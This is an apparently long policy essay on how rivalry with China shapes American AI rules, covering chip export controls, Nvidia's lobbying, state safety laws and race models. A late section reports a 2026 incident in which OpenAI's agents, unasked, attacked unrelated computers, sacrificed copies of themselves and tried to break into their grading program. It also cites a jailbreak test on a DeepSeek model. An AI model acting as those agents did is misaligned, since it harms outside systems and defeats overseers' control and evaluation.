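Weight security is the easiest rule to pass in this example, but no general federal law requires it. One possible reason is that strong protection delays research more than assumed in the table. If D were 3, the rule's value would be −k, and any government that cared about its lead would reject it. Another is that the rule would burden American developers, whose influence in Washington is not included in the formula.

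### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia had little influence when the chip controls began. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company had four lobbyists and spent $90,000 on lobbying in 2022. Yet China accounted for 21% of its revenue that year. BIS blocked its two best chips in 2022 and the weaker versions it had designed for China in 2023. The Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip comparable to one of those weaker versions, but the White House and other agencies refused, The Wire China reports. A former Commerce official thought Nvidia might have done better if it had accepted some limits. American makers of chipmaking equipment cooperated with officials, argued for narrow rules and kept much of their Chinese business.

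By 2025 Nvidia was spending nearly $5 million a year on lobbying and had 34 lobbyists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent a record $1.8 million. People familiar with Teter's contacts told CBS News that he sometimes called Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, several times a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump directly.

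Huang argued that chip controls were a bad way to beat China, so he did not need to persuade Trump to care less about beating it. His *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee says that "America must win the global AI competition". In the terms of the example, he claimed that D was high and R was low. Controls cost American companies a Chinese market that Huang valued at $50 billion, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that he also said restrictions had not slowed China. If he was right on both points, the controls would fail however much the government cared about the race.

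Policy moved a long way towards what Nvidia wanted in 2025. The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia had publicly attacked, and agreed to sales of the H20 and then the H200. The White House also urged members of Congress to oppose the GAIN AI Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

Lobbying probably contributed to these decisions. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that his language resembled Nvidia's private talking points. A former Commerce official told CBS News that Nvidia's efforts had led the department to put the company's success ahead of national security. But Trump also wanted a trade deal with China, and he might have offered chips as a concession anyway. Nvidia also did not get everything it wanted, since Trump continued to oppose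 sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

Nvidia was less successful in 2026. In July the Senate version of the defence bill included provisions based on the AI Overwatch Act. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove the chip restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report from the autumn. By 4 December congressional leaders had instead agreed to include the Match Act and two measures on chips in the final bill, Eastland reports:

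- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.

Congress still had to pass the bill.

The scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive clearly contributed to this change by making Nvidia a less persuasive lobbyist. The Business Times reports that Republican leaders who had mostly stayed quiet about the H200 sales a year earlier now spoke in favour of new limits. But the Senate had acted months before the scandal. The apparent cost of a ban had also fallen, because Beijing was restricting H200 purchases and Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China. In the example, a lower D makes a chip control easier to pass even if Nvidia's influence stays the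 same.

Nvidia also changed its position. In his December statement, Huang supported giving America first access to the best chips, which the GAIN AI Act was meant to guarantee. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat it. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill.

Nvidia's case shows that, even when countries are rivals, a powerful domestic company can get a rule that burdens foreign firms relaxed if the rule also costs the company money. It has a better chance if it can argue that the rule damages the country's lead.

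### Developers against developers

AI developers and their investors have mostly fought over safety rules, whose costs fall on developers at home. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes campaign groups that set out to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them. The largest, Leading the Future, received money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, together gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.

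NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, while the Anthropic-backed group Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the law survived.

Anthropic's support for stricter rules doesn't fit the idea that companies simply oppose whatever costs them money. It may support them because it believes they would make AI safer. But Salop and Scheffman's theory would also predict its support if Anthropic expected to comply more cheaply than its competitors. Campaign spending alone cannot show which motive matters more.

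Accidents have also influenced this debate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked for a stronger California law, and state officials recommended outside checks like those in the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The example predicts this when S rises, though rivalry with China probably had little to do with the veto.

The federal response is a better test because the federal government is the one competing with China. Trump's September agreement with six companies was voluntary. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues, and Representative Trahan was adding wider incident reporting to her bill. By early December, none of this had made any safety test compulsory.

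Nobody has measured S or k, so the formula could fit almost any single decision. The lack of a federal test, for example, could mean that S had not risen enough to outweigh a high k. The formula is more useful for comparing several decisions by one government, because the same k has to fit them all. An administration that rejects safety tests because it cares so much about its lead should not also sell good chips to its rival, unless it thinks, as Huang does, that the sales help America more than China.

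### Retaliation, allies and uncertainty

The formula leaves out the rival's response. Although Chinese companies have no votes in American elections, Beijing can hurt American companies that have influence in Washington. China answered American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. In May 2025 the United States retaliated with export controls on chip-design software, then lifted them in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales, The Wire China reports. If retaliation added 1 to D for the chip control in the example, k would have to be above 1 instead of 0.5 for the control to pass.

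The formula also leaves out allies. American controls on chipmaking equipment slow China much less if Chinese factories can buy the same machines from Japan or the Netherlands. The United States acted alone in October 2022, and both countries agreed to follow within four months, but their rules remained weaker. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan's government could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with the United States. The formula omits those losses, even though an ally that loses too much may stop cooperating.

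Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are more than two competitors. A state that sacrifices its own sales to hurt one rival may help another. Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 2013) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem instead of confronting it. Two countries dominate frontier AI, so Snidal's objection is weaker here than in ordinary trade.

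Uncertainty about R is the most serious omission. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, critics took it as evidence that chip controls had failed. David Sacks presented it as proof that Biden's policies had held back American companies without effectively restricting China, according to The National Law Review. But we can't tell from one good model how much better Chinese models would have been with more chips. Even Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department while it tightened the controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

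If the government in the example thought R was equally likely to be 3 or 0, it would expect a delay of 1.5. The chip control's value would then be 0.5k − 1, so it would pass only if k were above 2. R may also change over time. A control can slow Chinese developers for several years while giving Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. A government that expects the next few years to decide the race has reason to count the early delay and ignore the later competition.

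## Could something other than rivalry explain the pattern?

Rivalry is a poor explanation if the rules would have changed in the same way without it. Other possible causes are the legal powers that presidents already hold, a general dislike of regulation, visible failures of AI systems, and each country's institutions. These explanations lead to different predictions about who tightens which rules, and when.

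### What a president can do alone

A US president can restrict exports under existing statutes, but needs new legislation to impose most safety duties. So even a president who worried equally about foreign spies and faulty chatbots would probably produce more security rules than safety rules.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, ranks the laws that the government could use without new legislation. Bullock and colleagues found five especially promising: the Defense Production Act, the export regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The first three are national security or emergency laws. They wrote that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would "almost certainly require new legislation".

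Congress has passed little AI legislation. Most of what it has passed since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). A ban on DeepSeek in the Pentagon fits naturally in a defence bill, but a rule about loan applications does not. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Axios described Congress as "frozen" on AI and said that export controls, voluntary testing and procurement rules had become the administration's "shadow AI policy".

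The main counterexample is the reporting duty that President Biden imposed in 2023 without asking Congress. He used the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) called a 73-year-old national security law. Critics thought this stretched the act too far. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* proposes requiring Congress to approve such new interpretations. But a later Lawfare analysis shortlisted three laws that might let a president order the vetting of models, and it quickly dismissed all but the Defense Production Act.

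A president who wants safety duties therefore has at least one statute to try, but the next president can revoke those duties with a signature. Chip controls are also vulnerable, since President Trump relaxed several without asking Congress. Legal authority explains how quickly American rules can change better than it explains their direction.

### A general dislike of regulation

If ideology explains the pattern, AI safety rules should weaken when a deregulating government takes office, whatever China is doing. The FTC's retreat in the Rytr case fits this prediction. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also fits, since it favours deregulation and the pre-emption of state laws (Chmura, 2026, *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation*).

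Ideology is hard to separate from rivalry because the administration is wary of regulation on both grounds. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the administration fears that regulation will stifle innovation, slow adoption and end the US lead over China.

A government that simply disliked regulation would not have taken a share of Nvidia's revenue from China or pulled Anthropic's models off the market. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June 2026, AI executives who had financed Trump's deregulation campaign were asking for a formal framework because they found his improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed.

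Washington's policy is better described by an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which argues that the government is trying to speed up innovation while seeing more of what frontier models can do and gaining more control over their use, rather than simply moving from deregulation to regulation. A directive of 5 June 2026 supports this reading. According to Chatham House, it told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The administration may object less to government power over AI companies than to rules that protect the public from them.

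### Rules that follow failures

If incidents explain the pattern, rules should tighten soon after a visible failure and address that failure, whoever is in power. State chatbot laws followed the deaths of teenagers, and California considered stricter frontier rules after the Hugging Face attack.

The return of federal testing in 2026 also followed a shock. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the conflict between deregulation and national security was bound to force a change, and that Anthropic's Mythos model made it happen sooner. Once models can find and exploit flaws in critical software on their own, the argument that the market will regulate itself becomes untenable. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's early-access programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, and Trump signed his testing order the next month.

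Mythos was a warning rather than a failure. The Lawfare analysis explains why a warning could be enough to prompt a government to act. Frontier developers increasingly learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse do, so a government has reason to want early access before anyone is hurt. But if warnings count as incidents, this explanation becomes much easier to fit to events after the fact.

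Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the controls of June 2026 an overreaction to predictable safety concerns, according to PYMNTS. He also complained that officials had dismissed the risks. If he is right, the controls came when they did because of the jump in hacking ability, and they were so improvised because officials had not prepared earlier.

### Institutions in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

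In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) accept that threats and power explain why the United States, China and the European Union compete over advanced chips. They think these factors explain much less about why each prefers different tools. They look to constitutions, legal institutions and relations between government and industry to explain those preferences.

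**The United States.** Congress has given presidents broad powers over trade and investment. In 2019, Trump declared a national emergency to ban Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Subsidies are harder because Congress has to approve the money, and disputes over other spending nearly stopped the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking. Companies also lobby more effectively than in China or Europe, and BIS lacks the resources for its growing role. Bradford and her co-authors therefore expected Washington to favour export controls over large subsidies, and to keep the controls for a long time but struggle to enforce them.

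China's Communist Party can direct ministries, cities, state banks and companies towards one goal, and no independent court can stop it. In 2024 China put $47.5 billion into the third phase of its national chip fund, and officials have asked carmakers to buy up to a quarter of their chips from Chinese suppliers. The same system makes mistakes hard to correct because officials hesitate to report bad news to their superiors. After the government announced its first chip fund in 2014, cities rushed into badly planned projects, and some of those in Wuhan, Chengdu and Nanjing ran out of money. The party's legitimacy also depends partly on economic growth, so it has a reason not to restrict technology companies too heavily.

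The European Union has extensive powers over trade and the economy, but national security belongs to its 27 member states. In March 2023, for example, it was the Dutch government that decided to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, after an agreement with the United States and Japan. Funding is also spread across different sources, and only €3.3 billion of the €43 billion planned under the European Chips Act comes from the EU's own budget. Many Europeans are comfortable with state intervention, so the main obstacle to EU action is a lack of legal authority rather than a belief in free markets.

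The article is about chips, so applying it to safety rules takes some inference. This is fairly easy for Europe, where the EU can regulate products sold in its market but struggles to write common security rules. That helps explain why its main AI law protects the public while its text on research security is only a recommendation. In China, the party faces no independent court, so it can make companies submit chatbots for review. Its need for economic growth is a reason to exempt internal research, even without a foreign rival. In the United States, the article's argument suggests security controls will come from the president.

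It does not explain why the states would write safety rules. Wu adds that technology companies exploit differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests, which may help explain why the states have not all moved in the same direction.

Trump abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China within months of Bradford and colleagues writing that recent presidents of both parties had only been "ratcheting" up trade and investment restrictions. The article's emphasis on lobbying was a better guide to these decisions.

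### Seven observations

The table tests rivalry and the four alternatives against the same events. "Fits" means the explanation predicts what happened. "Partly" means it predicts only half of what happened, or explains how it could happen but not why. "Fails" means it predicts something else or gives no reason for the change.

| Observation | Rivalry | Legal authority | Ideology | Incidents | Institutions |
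|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on technology for China grew under Trump, Biden and Trump again | Fits | Partly | Fails | Fails* | Fits |
| Washington tightened chip and safety rules together, 2022–24 | Partly | Partly | Partly* | Fails* | Partly* |
| Federal safety policy turned in January 2025 | Fails* | Partly | Fits | Fails | Partly* |
| Washington let China buy better chips, 2025–26 | Fails* | Partly | Partly* | Fails | Partly |
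| Several US states tightened safety rules | Fails* | Partly | Partly* | Partly | No prediction |
| The EU delayed some AI duties and began enforcing others | Partly* | No prediction | Partly* | Fails | Partly* |
| Federal interest in testing returned in 2026 | Partly* | Partly | Fails | Fits* | Partly* |

Asterisks mark judgements that a reasonable reader could change. Several of the rivalry entries are judgements because nobody has measured the rivalry's intensity from year to year. Most of the institutional entries are judgements because the article does not cover safety rules. The unmarked entries rest mainly on dates, published reasons and legal powers. Adding up the marks like votes would be misleading, because some observations distinguish between the explanations much better than others.

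October 2023 is one of the most useful months for testing the rivalry explanation. BIS widened the chip controls that month, and Biden signed the order that created the reporting duty. Rivalry was already intense, since his national security adviser had called a year earlier for as large a lead over China as possible. A defender of the rivalry explanation could reply that the duty placed little burden on developers and also told the government how they protected their weights. Moderate rivalry can also coexist with safety rules in the cost-bearing model. But then something must have changed sharply by January 2025, and the obvious change was the new administration.

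Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That same day, in a trade memorandum that Steptoe quotes, he told the State and Commerce departments to find and close loopholes in the export controls. He had the legal power to keep or drop either policy, so legal authority cannot explain the choice. Dislike of regulation explains only the revocation. Rivalry could explain both decisions, but not why the revocation came that day rather than a year earlier. American alarm over DeepSeek's new model came mostly in the following days, too late to have prompted the revocation. The best explanation is that the new government disliked the safety rules and, like the previous one, wanted to keep advanced technology from China.

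State laws are harder to explain by ideology. Democrats govern California, New York and Illinois, which passed frontier laws, but they also govern Colorado, which weakened its AI act. Republican-governed Texas requires some disclosure of AI use. Incidents explain the chatbot laws well but the frontier laws poorly, because California and New York passed theirs before the Hugging Face attack.

None of the explanations accounts well for the European Union. Its duties on general-purpose models took effect on a date already set in law, so lawmakers would have had to act to stop them. They postponed only the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards were late but also to help competitiveness, so foreign competition partly explains the delay. But Bradford and colleagues observe that EU institutions have long used the deliberately vague word "competitiveness" to build support for economic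 policies. Some officials may have wanted lighter rules anyway and found competition a persuasive argument for them.

The federal return to testing best supports the incident explanation, but ideology and lobbying shaped the result. According to Chatham House, the order reportedly began with a 90-day review and ended with a voluntary 30-day one after companies lobbied. Legal authority also mattered. When officials wanted more than a voluntary review, they turned to export law, under which the Commerce Department claimed what the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls "expansive authority" over access to models.

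### Cause or justification?

Abiri writes that politicians and industry leaders have increasingly cited an arms race since 2022 to resist regulation. That timing suggests the argument alone did not decide federal policy. They used it for two years while the federal government added safety duties, and it prevailed only when an administration that already disliked those duties took office.

The Trump administration's approval of chip sales to China is hard to reconcile with its warnings that state AI laws would help China catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also questions whether China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), at least judging by its public behaviour. Both points are evidence that rivalry served partly as a justification, but they don't prove it, because officials can sincerely believe that China is racing even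 if it is not.

The argument has also persuaded few people who were not already inclined to deregulate. Congress twice declined to block state AI laws, the second time despite Trump's warning about China. Colorado weakened its own law, but mainly for local reasons.

Rivalry alone explains why American chip controls have grown for years, and much of why Washington restricts Chinese access to American data and capital. It explains only a small part of the loosening of safety rules, where it has mainly given officials a patriotic reason for changes that they or their supporters already wanted. If the rivalry with China had ended in 2024, Washington would probably have dropped many of its chip controls, but Trump would probably still have revoked the reporting duty Biden had imposed.

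## Does this combination make a country safer?

Officials who cite China to justify rules they already wanted could still be right that those rules protect the country. The best argument for combining tight security rules with loose safety rules is that a country should first get well ahead of its rival, then use the lead to be careful. This argument supports tight security rules much better than loose safety rules.

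### Lead first, care later

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the case for getting ahead in detail:

1. The United States keeps advanced chips from Chinese developers and stops them from copying American models.
2. Its lead in frontier models grows from several months to between 12 and 24.
3. With no rival close behind, American developers feel less pressure to release models before testing them, and governments are less afraid to regulate.
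4. Washington can discuss AI safety with Beijing from a position of strength.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take less care. It cites a CAISI test of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick to get around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for American models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

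By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was asking developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He wanted chip restrictions and better protection against model theft to keep China from overtaking the United States in the meantime.

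Others defend speed without promising to slow down later. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk holding back AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". But if a narrow lead is a reason to postpone safety rules, supporters of this view need to say how wide a lead would be enough, or the rules may be postponed indefinitely.

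### What a lead does in a model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

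A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader can work out how careful it can afford to be:

1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
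2. Overtaking would therefore be worth about s − Δ to the second team.
3. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e).
4. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
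| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Larger lead | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Larger lead, more enmity | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Same lead, less enmity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The second row supports Anthropic's argument that a larger lead makes it easier to take care. The third shows that the argument could fail if restrictions on China increase the American lead by half but nearly double the enmity, because the leader would then take less care than before. This risk is hard to measure, but the reaction to Amodei's essay was not encouraging. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

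The model gives little support for delaying safety precautions. In it, the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions before finishing the AI, and then wins narrowly. Once someone has built the AI, it either works or causes a disaster, so it is too late to add precautions. A government that builds a lead but never uses it for safety gets none of the benefit shown in the table.

Real competition has no single finish line, as Anthropic points out, so some mistakes can be corrected. A country may also be unable to tell how far ahead it is. The model is still useful because it is easy to assume that a country with a lead will be cautious, when the lead only means that it would give up less by being cautious.

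A newer model of a two-player AI race also casts doubt on relying on chip controls alone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, which comes from a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the country behind rushes to catch up. The danger ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more for safety than another round of export controls.

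### Is the American lead durable?

Abiri accepts the AI race for the sake of argument and asks whether sacrificing safety rules would help a country win it securely. He thinks this "Regulation Sacrifice" makes sense only if the country's lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting ahead adds more security than it takes away. He rejects all three conditions.

His evidence on the first is that American leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year.

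These figures are old by the standards of AI. They may also exaggerate how far China had caught up, because a gap on any test shrinks once the best models approach full marks. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. On a public test of advanced science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%.

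Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap. According to NDTV, the institute estimated in 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 reached first place on a coding leaderboard within hours of its release. But when the British and American institutes gave it 41 flaws from Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit, it never gained full control of the target. The leading American models did so in 20 cases, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

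The United States still leads China in AI, though Abiri's figures might suggest otherwise. Its lead is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. Following saves Chinese developers effort because they can distill American models, copy methods that have already worked, and perhaps steal secrets. If the estimate is roughly right, better security could double the lead.

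Even a steady lead does not give a country lasting control over any particular ability. If China stays eight months behind, a Chinese model can do in September what an American model could do in January. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so criminals may have the ability by then too.

An eight-month lead can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, before models of similar ability were widely available. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This is the best evidence that a short lead can protect people, and the protection came from taking care during the lead rather than afterwards.

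It is less clear that the country with the best frontier models will also be the most powerful. Chan told Congress that Beijing aims to spread AI through industry, health care and government services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models is supposed to become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, which the lead-first argument does not explain precisely.

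### Do safety rules slow developers much?

Abiri's second claim is that well-designed rules need not slow innovation. Two of his examples support this only weakly, because they compare one form of regulation with another. He reports that a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision cut the time to approval by 40%, and that the median time to review a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms. These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but they don't show that it is as fast as having no regulation.

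In another of Abiri's examples, a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies rather than AI, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. He acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites estimates that American banking reforms after the financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

One of Abiri's Chinese examples supports his opponents. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed its security. Abiri uses this to show that China does regulate AI, and adds that most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. But on some estimates the whole American lead is only about six months, so a review that stopped American development for that long would be a serious setback in a close race.

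But developers can delay a release without stopping development. ChinaTalk gives the example of American developers who hold each new model back for six extra months of safety tests while they continue to build the next one. If Chinese developers gain about six months by learning from released American models, they lose roughly that much when the models arrive late, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. This works only if good security keeps the unreleased models and the methods behind them secret.

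ChinaTalk also considers a harsher policy that limits developers' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. It expects the United States would lose part of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the one before, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. China's shortage of chips also helps preserve the US lead. These are estimates of untried policies, but they suggest that tight security rules let a country adopt safety rules with less risk to its lead. Washington has instead combined tight security rules with looser safety rules.

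Most of the safety rules that governments loosened would have caused far less delay than either of ChinaTalk's scenarios. A 30-day review, the maximum under Trump's voluntary scheme, would use up about an eighth of an eight-month lead even if all development stopped during it. The reporting duty that Trump repealed did not require developers to wait for approval. Colorado's original rules on hiring and lending software would have barely delayed the training of frontier models, so weakening them barely helps anyone win the race.

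The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Abiri's. Some safety rules would slow the leading developers, but governments have mostly loosened rules that would not have slowed them much.

### Does getting there first bring more security?

Abiri's third objection is that a country that races to develop AI without safeguards creates the dangers it wants to avoid. He expects more cyberattacks and misinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. This last possibility also weakens the case for seeking a lead in AI. Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

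Evidence from 2026 supports the first of Abiri's warnings but does not fully support his remedy. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model got halfway on average and finished one attempt in ten. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. American safety rules cannot put safeguards into a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, so Anthropic is right that domestic regulation alone does not remove this threat.

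Loosening American rules doesn't reduce the threat either. It would do so only if faster progress gave defenders useful tools early enough and developers kept those tools from attackers. Keeping them from attackers takes testing and controlled access. Anthropic's partners could safely use Mythos to repair software because the company had not released it to everyone.

Amodei (2026) does not argue for the whole combination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes principles for AI legislation and says the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Amodei wants a lead in order to make room for safety rules, so his argument gives a government no reason to abolish them.

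### Protected weights and hidden hazards

Security supports safety most directly when it stops people from running a model without its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 protected everyone who reached the model through the company's servers, but it would not have protected anyone from a stolen copy. RAND's higher security levels for model weights therefore matter to the public as well as to the developer's shareholders.

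Secrecy can also make people less safe by hiding a danger from those who could fix it. This happened during the Second World War at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. The Army did not tell the workers what the uranium was for or what made it dangerous to store. The physicist Richard Feynman described the result in his memoirs.

Emilio Segrè, who worked with Feynman at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, visited the plant and saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium atoms. A far smaller amount dissolved in water could therefore start a chain reaction and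 release deadly radiation.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the problem. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, told him to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for Oak Ridge's safety unless the people there understood how the material behaved. The Army relented, and engineers redesigned the plant. The staff needed to know how neutrons behave in water and how far apart to keep the containers, but they did not need to know how to build a bomb.

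The same distinction is useful for AI. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They modeled two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. But they caution in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

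Their result concerns information about who is ahead, not about what might go wrong. A developer can keep its weights and training methods secret and still warn others about a security weakness in a test environment. A detailed description of a weakness may teach criminals to exploit it, which is a reason to start by telling only the people who can repair it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic instead kept the details from the company that had to make the repair.

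### A threat that began in a developer's tests

In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack. According to The New Indian Express's summary, OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program grading them.

Rules aimed at foreign outsiders did not address this threat. Even perfect export controls would not have made the attack less likely, because OpenAI had not bought its chips from a smuggler or rented them to a foreign customer. No spy had stolen the model's weights, and a nationality check on users would have found nothing because the agents were working inside an American company's own test.

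Some security measures could have helped. RAND recommends a completely isolated network to defend against the most capable spies, and this would also make it much harder for a model to reach the internet. But no general federal law requires developers to build one. The more relevant rules would have covered how OpenAI contained its agents during tests, how it monitored them, and whom it had to tell when they escaped.

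Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, according to The Decoder. A rule that kept all capable models away from outsiders would also have kept them from Hugging Face. But this doesn't make it safe to publish every model's weights, since attackers can use them too.

A longer lead over China would not have prevented the attack either. The country with the most advanced models is likely to meet new hazards of this kind first, in its own laboratories. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by one developer's chief executive. His proposed remedy at least addresses the source of the problem, because it would give outside evaluators ongoing access to a company's training and testing as well as its finished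 models.

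## Is this a race to the bottom?

Lawyers and economists usually use "race to the bottom" to mean that governments lower their standards to attract or keep businesses that could go elsewhere, though people sometimes use it for any competition that weakens a rule. Little of the recent loosening of AI safety rules fits the narrower meaning.

### Delaware and its critics

American companies can register in any state and do business in all the others. According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002), states therefore competed for registration revenue by relaxing their company laws, and Delaware won. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis complained in 1933 that the race was "one not of diligence but of laxity".

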